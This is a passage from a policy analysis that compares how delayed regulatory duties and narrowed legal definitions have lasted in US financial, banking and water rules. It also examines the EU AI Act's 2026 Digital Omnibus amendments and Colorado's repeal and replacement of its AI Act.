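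The commission adopted the $8 billion figure unanimously in November, according to A&O Shearman's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer* (2018). Five months earlier, Commissioner Rostin Behnam had dissented from the proposal, which also contained several other exemptions. In his *Statement of Dissent of Commissioner Rostin Behnam before the Open Commission Meeting* (2018), he warned that the commission might be willing to use the small-dealer exception to undermine the definition of a swap dealer. The November rule left the other exemptions for later.

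The $8 billion figure has not changed since 2018, but the method of counting toward it has, and this changes the definition. In December 2025, CFTC staff said they would not recommend action against firms that left certain energy swaps out of the total. Cadwalader's *CFTC Energy End-User Swaps Pilot Program Reflects Renewed Reassessment* (2026) explains that electricity companies had asked for this because rising energy prices could push a firm over the threshold even if it dealt no more than before. Staff called it a three-month pilot, but the three months apply only to the reports that firms must file. The exemption itself lasts until the commission issues a rule or guidance on the subject, according to Ariyan's *CFTC Grants Relief for Energy Commodity End-User Swaps from Dealer Threshold*. By March 2026 the commission was considering similar treatment for farm products and critical minerals,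 and asking whether to leave out other types of swap, according to Willkie's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

The SEC's half of the 2012 rule covers swaps based on individual companies' shares or debts, including credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Its threshold for credit default swaps was also $3 billion, with a higher threshold of $8 billion for an initial period. For other swaps, the figures were $150 million and $400 million. Under a formula in the rule, the initial period was due to end on 8 November 2026. SEC staff were supposed to report on the thresholds by November 2024 but had not done so by January 2026, when the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) kept the higher figures until 8 May 2028.

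One reason the SEC extended the delay was that it might later loosen the definition. Registration depends on a firm's dealing over the previous twelve months, so firms might have started counting toward the lower thresholds in November 2025. The SEC did not want them to spend money preparing for thresholds it might later raise. After the 2026 staff report, the SEC invited comments on whether to let the lower thresholds take effect or propose new ones. Two trade associations asked it to make the higher thresholds permanent, according to FindKnowDo's *ISDA and SIFMA Urge SEC Not to Lower Security-Based Swap Dealer Thresholds*.

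Two agencies started from the same 2012 rulemaking. One changed the definition and the other kept extending the delay, but fourteen years later neither has let its threshold fall to $3 billion.

### The threshold for large banks

SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, was among the firms that wrote to the CFTC in 2018. It supported keeping the swap threshold at $8 billion or raising it, and estimated that registering would cost each firm $8 million to $10 million initially and $2 million a year after that. Silicon Valley Bank later became the best-known test case for a different regulatory threshold.

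The Dodd-Frank Act also required the Federal Reserve to supervise banks with at least $50 billion in assets more strictly, through regular stress tests and tougher requirements on capital and on cash they could raise quickly. In May 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold to $250 billion. Supporters argued that medium-sized banks did not threaten the financial system as the largest banks did and should not bear the same costs. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

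It used that power sparingly. In 2019 it and the other bank regulators relaxed requirements for banks in that range and for some with up to $700 billion. Some of these changes went further than the 2018 law required, according to bankregblog's *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. The law's new definition therefore removed some protection directly, and regulators used their discretion to remove more.

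Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with roughly $200 billion in assets, well above the old threshold and below the new one. In its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for underestimating the problems and then doing too little about those they found. It also blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a less assertive style of supervision. It concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, although they "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

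The Federal Reserve's independent inspector general put less weight on the rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general criticised the supervisors more and blamed the looser rules for weaker supervision only during the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the Federal Reserve's review, thought the list of causes should include inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 law.

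The inspector general's exception matters because the 2018 law completely released banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, also said that much of Silicon Valley Bank's risk had built up before it reached $100 billion, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors have stepped-up vigilance since SVB*. The official accounts disagree about how much the new threshold contributed to the failure, but they are reasonably consistent about when it would have mattered. It let a fast-growing bank take on risk for several years before stricter supervision began.

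A large bank failure is about the best opportunity supporters of a stricter definition could hope for. On the day the review came out, Barr promised to revisit the rules for banks above $100 billion, including stress tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). Regulators proposed tougher capital rules for those banks that July but never adopted that version, and Congress does not appear to have lowered the $250 billion line since. The definition has now lasted eight and a half years, even after such a failure.

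The strict definition was less durable. Congress set the $50 billion threshold in 2010, soon after the financial crisis, and replaced it within eight years, so definitions are not always hard to reverse.

### "Waters of the United States"

The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a permit to pollute or fill "navigable waters", which it defines only as "the waters of the United States". Congress left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers to work out which waters that covers. A farmer or builder needs a federal permit to fill a seasonal stream, or a marsh that drains into a river, only if the phrase includes it.

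The Supreme Court considered the question in *Rapanos v. United States* in 2006 but produced no majority opinion. *Clean Water Act regulatory update* (Payne, 2026) describes the two tests that officials used for most of the next 17 years. One covered streams and wetlands that held water on a relatively permanent basis, and the other covered those with a significant connection to larger waters downstream. The second test covered much more land, and successive governments fought over it.

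| Definition | Took effect | What ended it | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama administration, broader | August 2015 | The Trump administration repealed it in December 2019 | Just over four years, though courts blocked it in many states |
| Trump administration, narrower | June 2020 | A federal court struck it down in August 2021 | Fourteen months |
| Biden administration, broader | March 2023 | The Supreme Court rejected part of it in May 2023 | Two months |

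In the gaps, the agencies went back to a version from the 1980s. Each government said it wanted to make the law clearer but disagreed with the previous one about how much water the law should protect.

In May 2023, the Supreme Court ended much of the argument when it rejected the broader test in *Sackett v. EPA*. It held that the Clean Water Act covers only relatively permanent waters and wetlands with a continuous surface connection to them. That September, the Biden administration rewrote its definition to match the ruling.

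The rewriting has continued, but within narrower limits. In March 2025 the second Trump administration issued guidance on the court's phrase "continuous surface connection", and in November 2025 the EPA and the army proposed a new definition that would tie both parts of the court's test to whether water is present in the wet season. Officials called it the "final word", but seven months later they sent an addition to the White House for review (E&E News, *EPA heads back to the drafting board on WOTUS rule*). On 4 September 2026 the EPA (2026) sought public comment on that addition and repeated that it wanted a "durable" definition. The comment period ran until 9 October (Murray, 2026, *WOTUS Fatigue?*).

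How long each change lasts depends heavily on who made it. An agency can rewrite its own definition, and a new president can order it to. But *Sackett* interpreted the act itself, so restoring the broader test would take a new law or a new decision from the court. Environmental groups can still regain some protections within the court's limits, but a government that wants a narrower definition has much more room to act. After years in which each side undid the other's work, the narrowing that looks likely to last came from the court, whose justices don't face election.

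### How the five compare

| Rule | Outcome | How long the weaker version has lasted |
|---|---|---|
| REAL ID | A delay that ended | 17 years |
| Cadillac tax | A delay that became repeal | Nearly nine years since the first start date, with no end in sight |
| Swap dealers (CFTC) | A delay that became a definition | Nearly nine years since the threshold was first due to fall |
| Large banks | A definition that lasted | Eight and a half years |
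| Waters of the United States | A definition that kept changing until a court narrowed it | Fourteen months for the 2020 version, three and a half years so far for the court's |

If definition changes outlast delays, a duty should usually take effect when a delay runs out. That mostly did not happen in the three delays here. Congress or an agency extended each delay at least once, and only REAL ID ended with the duty in force. The longest-lasting weakening that has ended was also a delay. The bias toward well-known delays matters most for this comparison.

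The evidence on changed definitions is mixed. The bank threshold has lasted, as the theory predicts, but the agencies' definitions of protected waters barely outlived the administrations that wrote them. Ease of change partly explains the difference, since changing the bank threshold takes an act of Congress and changing the waters definition took only a new rule. But the CFTC can also change its swap threshold with a new rule, and it has kept the threshold at $8 billion under three presidents.

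The strength of the opposition probably explains more. The CFTC's 2018 proposal on the swap dealer threshold drew 43 letters, most of them from banks, energy companies and their trade associations. The 2025 proposal on protected waters drew roughly 220,000 comments, according to Sidley's *EPA and the Army Corps Seek Comment on Another WOTUS Alternative*. Farmers and builders oppose every broad definition of protected waters, while environmental groups and some states oppose every narrow one, so the losing side is ready to seek a new definition when the government changes. Few people outside finance have a view on how much swap trading makes a firm a dealer. A technical threshold in an AI law, such as the amount of computing power that makes a model count as "frontier", may attract about as little public attention.

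The swap case also shows why duration is a poor guide to harm. The lower threshold would have added less than one ten-thousandth, by value, of the financial swaps that the CFTC studied. On that measure, a century under the higher threshold would lose the equivalent of less than four days of full coverage, while the Cadillac tax has already lost nearly nine years of full coverage.

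## The EU AI Act as amended in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act of 2024 by postponing some rules and narrowing some definitions. The same lawmakers made both changes at the same time and under the same pressures, which allows a more direct comparison than the American cases, such as the stricter swap-dealer threshold that regulators delayed for six years and then dropped. But the Omnibus only took effect in late July 2026, so it is too early to observe how long either change lasts. The evidence comes from the law's wording, how lawmakers arrived at it, and what will happen if nobody acts again.

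### What counts as high-risk

The AI Act bans a few practices, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and puts most of its detailed requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Its purpose may appear on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing who gets credit. Or it may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device. AI in a product counts only if it is a "safety component" (or is itself the product) and if the product must pass a safety assessment by an outside body.

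The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. A provider may conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must then write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

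None of these high-risk duties had started when the EU changed them. The first were due on 2 August 2026.

### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The main reason given in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) was a delay in the support that companies needed. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply, and national governments were behind in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would check whether they did.

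Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, expected to finish negotiating in late April. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they missed that target because they disagreed about the list of regulated products. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have started.

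The Commission proposed the delay, but it left the definition of "safety component" unchanged and kept machinery under the Act's full requirements. Parliament and the Council changed both during the negotiations, before the delay had begun. The 2 August deadline probably helped these changes pass. Without a deal by then, the original duties would have begun, so anyone who badly wanted the delay had a reason to give way on other points.

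### The new dates

| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
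| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards or other guidance. It would have issued a decision once enough of this support existed, and companies would then have had six or twelve months to comply. Two final start dates would have limited the delay if the standards never arrived.

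Parliament and the Council rejected this design, according to A&O Shearman. Parliament wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", in the words of a press release reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That reason is sensible, because under the Commission's plan a company could not have known when its six months would begin. A conditional start would also have let businesses, which help write technical standards, gain time by finishing them slowly.

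But lawmakers fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed, which ruled out an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, its proposal would have started the rules for listed uses on 1 July 2027. Under the final law they begin five months later, even if the standards are ready early.

The Commission had asked for a longer delay than it got on only one duty, which was to mark AI-generated images, sound and text so that they can be detected. Providers whose systems were already on the market had four extra months to comply, instead of six.

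Delaying the high-risk rules also leaves some systems exempt after the delay ends. The Act does not cover a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, unless someone later changes its design significantly. The Omnibus postpones this cut-off along with the start date. Lawmakers explain in a recital (a numbered paragraph at the front of an EU law that gives reasons for it) that selling one unit before the cut-off exempts every later unit of the same model.

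Suppose that every hiring tool stays on sale for exactly five years without a significant change. The last exempt tools would then leave the market in December 2032, five years after the delay ends, instead of in August 2031 under the original dates. The whole phase-in moves by 16 months, so the loss is equivalent to 16 months of full coverage, but the effect lasts much longer than the delay itself. The loss would be larger if companies rushed products out before the new cut-off. Most hiring software will probably lose its exemption sooner because it changes often, but the controller in a lift could keep one for many years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

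### The narrower "safety component"

Under the old definition, a component qualified as a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system", or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangered people or property. The Act did not define "safety function".

The Omnibus keeps both tests and adds an explanation of the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its "intended purpose" is preventing or reducing dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency" and similar purposes such as convenience and quality control. Paragraph 1b, also new, brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

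Lawmakers said the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. They had a point, because a camera that picks broken biscuits off a production line is part of a regulated machine, and a cautious lawyer might have advised treating it as a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) correctly describes the new test as narrower, but the failure test remains and should still cover most components that could hurt someone by breaking.

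Classification is doubtful for components that add protection but are not dangerous when they fail. Suppose a company sells an AI camera as a maintenance convenience, and the camera warns engineers when a lift cable is worn. If the camera stops working, the lift is arguably no more dangerous than one that never had a camera. The classification then depends on the camera's "intended purpose", which the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company could therefore influence whether its product is classified as high-risk by how it describes the product. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the Omnibus gives the companies that apply the rule more discretion.

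The narrower meaning of "safety component" also applies outside the product rules, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Omnibus also inserts references to the Act's "safety component" into seven articles of the EU's aviation law. A cross-reference is easier to undo than a copied definition, because the aviation law would normally follow if the EU widened the term in the AI Act. But the link might make reversal harder politically, because airlines and aircraft makers would have a stake in the definition too.

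According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the exclusion of performance features applies to products from 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin. Product makers will therefore never have to comply under the old definition. As with the CFTC's $3 billion threshold, nobody loses a protection they already had, which makes opposition much harder to organise.

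### Machinery and other products

The Omnibus also moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's product list. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Very little of the Act applies to products in Section B, and the law for each sector is supposed to impose those requirements instead.

Manufacturers had complained about overlapping rules, and lawmakers wanted machinery makers to deal with one law instead of two, but did not intend to lower the standard. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those in the Act and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and will use the Act's narrower meaning of "safety component".

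Formally, the transfer takes nothing away, but it changes what happens if nobody acts. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the Act's requirements would have applied to it in August 2028 without any further decision. Now the Commission has to write new rules first, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. If the Commission is late, the ordinary machinery rules still apply but the AI requirements don't. Late preparation was the reason for the Omnibus, so delay is a real risk.

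By contrast, the Act applies in full to the products left in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, unless the Commission makes exceptions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where sector law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements in those cases. Its power to do this lasts five years and then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also withdraw the power at any time.

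The law has two ways of avoiding duplicate rules, and they carry different risks. A missed deadline would leave a gap in protection for machinery, but for lifts it would only mean extra paperwork for some companies.

### One feature under both texts

The maker of a packaging machine might add an AI feature that adjusts the motor to save electricity. Machines of this type must pass an outside safety assessment. In the harmless version, a fault in the feature can waste power but cannot hurt anyone, while in the dangerous version, a fault could make the machine speed up and injure the operator. The table shows what the AI rules would require of a new model of the machine launched in November 2027 or in 2030.

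| Version and launch date | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, November 2027 | Probably nothing, but "safety function" is undefined, so a cautious maker might comply | Nothing |
| Harmless, 2030 | The same uncertainty | Nothing |
| Dangerous, November 2027 | Full high-risk duties under the AI Act | Nothing yet |
| Dangerous, 2030 | Full high-risk duties under the AI Act | Similar duties under the machinery regulation, provided the Commission has written them |

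In this example, the definition change lasts longer than the one-year delay because it has no end date, but it does much less harm. It affects the harmless version and removes only a duty that may never have existed. The delay removes a duty that clearly did exist for the dangerous version.

The transfer to the machinery regulation could upset that conclusion. If the Commission has still not added the AI requirements to that regulation by 2030, the dangerous version will be subject to no AI-specific duties, long after the official delay has ended. Nobody would have voted for that outcome, and readers could not detect it from the dates in the law. They would have to know to check the machinery regulation for the missing requirements.

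The earlier simple model gives a rough estimate of how much coverage the definition change would have to remove to matter more than the delay. The 12-month delay for products removes one year of full coverage if nobody extends it. With the same 4% yearly chance of reversal, the definition change would do as much harm if it removed 4% of the coverage. It may well remove less if courts and officials read the failure test broadly, or more if providers can persuade them that the test doesn't apply.

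### Registration, smaller firms and staff training

The Commission had proposed a weaker Act in some places than lawmakers accepted. It wanted providers to no longer have to register systems that had a listed use but that they had judged not to be high-risk. Providers would still have documented their reasoning, but only authorities could have asked to see it. Outsiders would have had no way to learn which companies had exempted themselves.

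Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system low-risk or list the countries where they offer it. The public can still see that a company has claimed an exemption, and under which of the Act's conditions, but learns less about its reasons.

The Act's duty to train staff in AI had a similar history. From February 2025, it required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training. The final law leaves the duty with companies but requires them only to "support the development" of their staff's knowledge, without having to guarantee any particular level.

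The original Act made allowances for small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus also extends several of them to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. These firms can submit simpler technical documents and face lower maximum fines. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system that was previously limited to the very smallest. Their products must still meet the same level of protection. These changes cover a great many firms, and small developers can also build dangerous systems, so the effect depends on how much the simpler documents leave out.

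### New bans and untouched duties

The Omnibus also strengthened the Act by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools made for that purpose and general image generators that predictably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026. Agence Europe links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok.

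The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. A single European regulator may find it easier to enforce the rules against a large developer than 27 national regulators of varying size would.

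The Omnibus did not amend the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55, which already applied. Neither their start date nor the definitions of who must comply changed in 2026. These duties cover the most capable models and are the part of the Act closest to the companies' frontier safety frameworks. The Omnibus relaxed the rules for AI in hiring, credit, machinery and similar uses, which can do a lot of harm but are not the main subject of frontier safety.

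### The case for the Omnibus and the case against it

Supporters mostly made practical arguments. Companies cannot easily comply with standards that don't exist, and many will spend money on the wrong things if each has to guess what the law requires. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, who said the law would provide legal certainty and create "the conditions for innovation and growth". The Commission initially estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. That is at most about one euro for each person in the EU, and it includes savings from removing a registration duty that lawmakers later kept.

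Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that critics thought Europe was "caving in to Big Tech". That criticism fits the delay better than the rest of the law. Large technology companies sell tools for hiring and other listed uses, so they gain 16 months. But the narrower definition and the machinery transfer mainly help manufacturers, and the AI Office gained power over the large developers. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concludes that the Omnibus neither suspends the Act nor deregulates wholesale, which seems about right.

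A more specific complaint is that the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies a major EU proposal. The Commission argued that its amendments were technical and did not affect which AI systems the Act regulates. That was a fair description of much of the original proposal, although a 16-month delay is hard to call technical. Parliament and the Council then changed the meaning of "safety component" and moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission's argument does not cover these later changes, which are the most likely to last.

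Lawmakers also maintained that the Omnibus would not reduce the level of protection. That is at least arguable for the changed definition but hard to accept for the delay, because people assessed by AI for a job or a loan in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original Act would have given them.

### Extending the delay or restoring the definition

Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law, and both Parliament and the Council must agree to it. A future majority in Parliament that wanted the old definition back could ask the Commission for a proposal but could not pass one by itself. The narrower definition should therefore be fairly durable. The old one lasted only two years, but all three institutions wanted to lighten the Act when they narrowed the definition, and all three would have to change their minds to restore the old one.

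The new dates have the same protection in theory, but the EU took only about eight months to move the old ones. The delay is also likely to come under pressure first, because if the standards are late again, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2025. Lawmakers seem to have expected this, since they urged the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". The Commission proposed the first delay about eight and a half months before the original date. A second proposal with the same lead time before the December 2027 deadline would come in March 2027.

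The definition, by contrast, can change in practice without another vote. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that new draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk coincided with the final law's publication. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, but providers will rely on them when classifying their own systems. A broad reading of when a failure "would endanger" someone could restore much of the coverage the new definition removed, and a narrow one could exempt many more systems.

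## Colorado's AI Act, postponed before it applied

Colorado postponed its AI Act and then repealed it before it took effect, while the EU's delay still has a year to run. The Colorado law, passed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in the United States and was due to start on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers moved the start to 30 June 2026, then repealed the law less than seven weeks before that date. Its replacement is narrower and starts on 1 January 2027. Both Colorado laws cover ordinary uses of AI such as hiring and lending, unlike California's frontier AI law.

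### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to stop AI from discriminating in important decisions about people. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" extended the definition to systems that apply the same formula to everyone but still unlawfully disadvantage a group.

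The act defined a "consequential decision" as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Coloradan got something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms: education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The "substantial factor" test was easy to meet, because the system's output only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing the result.

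The act placed duties on developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, such as a bank that uses one to assess borrowers. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. Developers had to give deployers documents on training data, testing and known risks. If they learned that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

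The act required deployers to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year and report any discrimination they found. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments. Deployers also had to tell people about the AI before the decision and explain a bad outcome. Those affected could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

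### A rewrite that became a delay

Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a month later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's chief sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a joint letter to address some of the complaints. They also said they were willing to delay enforcement.

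The first attempt to change the act's definitions came before any delay. In the Colorado General Assembly's 2025 regular session, *Senate Bill 25-318* would have redefined "algorithmic discrimination" as a use of AI that results in a violation of other applicable law. The bill failed, and so did a last-minute attempt to postpone the act.

Polis then added AI to the agenda of an August 2025 special session that was mainly about a budget gap of roughly $750 million. Lawmakers filed four AI bills. Rodriguez's bill, Senate Bill 4, started as a full rewrite of the act. An early version had new definitions, disclosure duties and individual data rights, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

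On the evening of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues they had the framework of a deal, but it fell apart by the next morning, mainly over liability. An amendment would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally means that someone harmed by a biased hiring tool could recover full damages from either the software company or the employer. Technology companies warned that no other state had such a rule and that AI development would leave Colorado, according to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer advocates, unions, educators and other businesses had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability".

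The special session could not end until lawmakers settled the AI question, so on Monday Rodriguez replaced the rewrite with a change of date. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 2. The House first voted for a start date of 1 October 2026, then accepted the Senate's date of 30 June by 48 votes to 14, as Privacy World (2025) reports. The final version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* changes the date throughout the act but does not change the definitions.

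The new date gave lawmakers a full regular session to try again to change the act. The session would open on 14 January 2026 and last 120 days, but under the old date the act would have applied 18 days after it opened. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act, took her name off the bill and said she would not support "kicking the can down the road".

### Repeal and replacement

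Polis set up a working group in October 2025. The group released a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it "nearly verbatim", according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill on 1 May, and Titone cosponsored it. It passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The 2024 act had passed the House by only 41 to 22 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

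The new law repeals the 2024 provisions and enacts different ones in their place, which Mahoney and Thelen would call displacement. It also amounts to a second postponement, since Coloradans now have to wait another six months for any protection. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps the term "consequential decision" but changes what it covers:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
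| AI covered | Output assists a consequential decision and could change the result | Output "materially influences" the decision: it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| "Consequential decision" | Material legal or similarly significant effect on provision, denial, cost or terms, in eight areas | Concerns access, eligibility, selection or pay in seven areas, without legal services; differences in price or terms count only if likely to limit or fundamentally alter access |
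| "Algorithmic discrimination" | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | The term no longer appears |
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers | None |
| Checks by deployers | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment, yearly review for discrimination | None, but they must keep records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
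| After a bad outcome | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review where technically feasible | Description of the AI's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

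Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a poor score, and the manager, who has also read a bad reference, rejects the applicant. Under the 2024 act the software was high-risk, because the score could have changed the result. Under the 2026 act the landlord can argue that the manager rejected the applicant because of the reference and that the score had no effect. The applicant can reply that the act lists "scoring" among the ways an output affects an outcome.

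The act lets the attorney general set presumptions about what counts as material influence, which can affect who wins such arguments. His draft rules of August 2026 propose detailed standards, according to Byte Back (2026), so the definition could still become broader or narrower without another legislative vote.

The loss of the yearly assessments probably matters more than the narrower definition. Discrimination by software usually appears as a pattern across many people, and the new act doesn't require anyone to look for such patterns. An employer that tests its hiring tool might discover that the tool rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, but a rejected applicant learns only about their own case.

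Discrimination remains illegal under other state laws, and the 2026 act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under them. The act divides fault according to each company's share and adds no new joint and several liability, which gives technology companies most of what they wanted in August 2025. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination.

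In a few respects, the new act reaches further than the old one. It ends conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses, which brings in many more firms (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). It also protects people outside Colorado when a company assesses them for an opportunity in the state. But it now largely exempts most of Colorado's health-care providers.

### Costs, vagueness and federal pressure

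Polis objected to the 2024 act mainly because of its cost to businesses and to state and local government, according to the law firm Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). He had a point about government at least. Groups representing school boards and school executives said schools could not afford to comply by February 2026, and a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2025) says other state agencies had received no dedicated funding for the act's reporting and risk-management duties. More money would have solved that problem without any change to the definitions. The claims about business costs are harder to judge, because no company ever had to comply.

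Businesses also complained that the act was vague. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally unclear, according to CFO Dive. Enterprise DNA, a business-training company, reports that the US Justice Department joined the suit and that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws.

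Ropes & Gray (2026) attributes the new law to scrutiny from both the federal government and the governor. xAI's lawsuit can't explain much of the law's content, because the working group had released its text the month before. The lawsuit may help explain why the bill went from introduction to signature in only two weeks. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the EU's deal to delay its AI Act among the concerns that led Colorado to set up the group, but the EU reached that deal in May 2026, seven months after the group began work.

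Consumer advocates lost the main argument but won rights to an explanation and to human review. Progressive Democrats had complained in August 2025 that large technology companies were stalling so they could undo the act's protections. The 2026 sponsors defended their version as a fair balance. Rodriguez had been trying since 2024 to replace some of the act's most demanding provisions, including its appeals process, so industry did not simply force the rewrite on him.

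### A new start date and new requests for time

The new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 as of 20 November 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Only the powers to write rules and a few administrative provisions are in force so far. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

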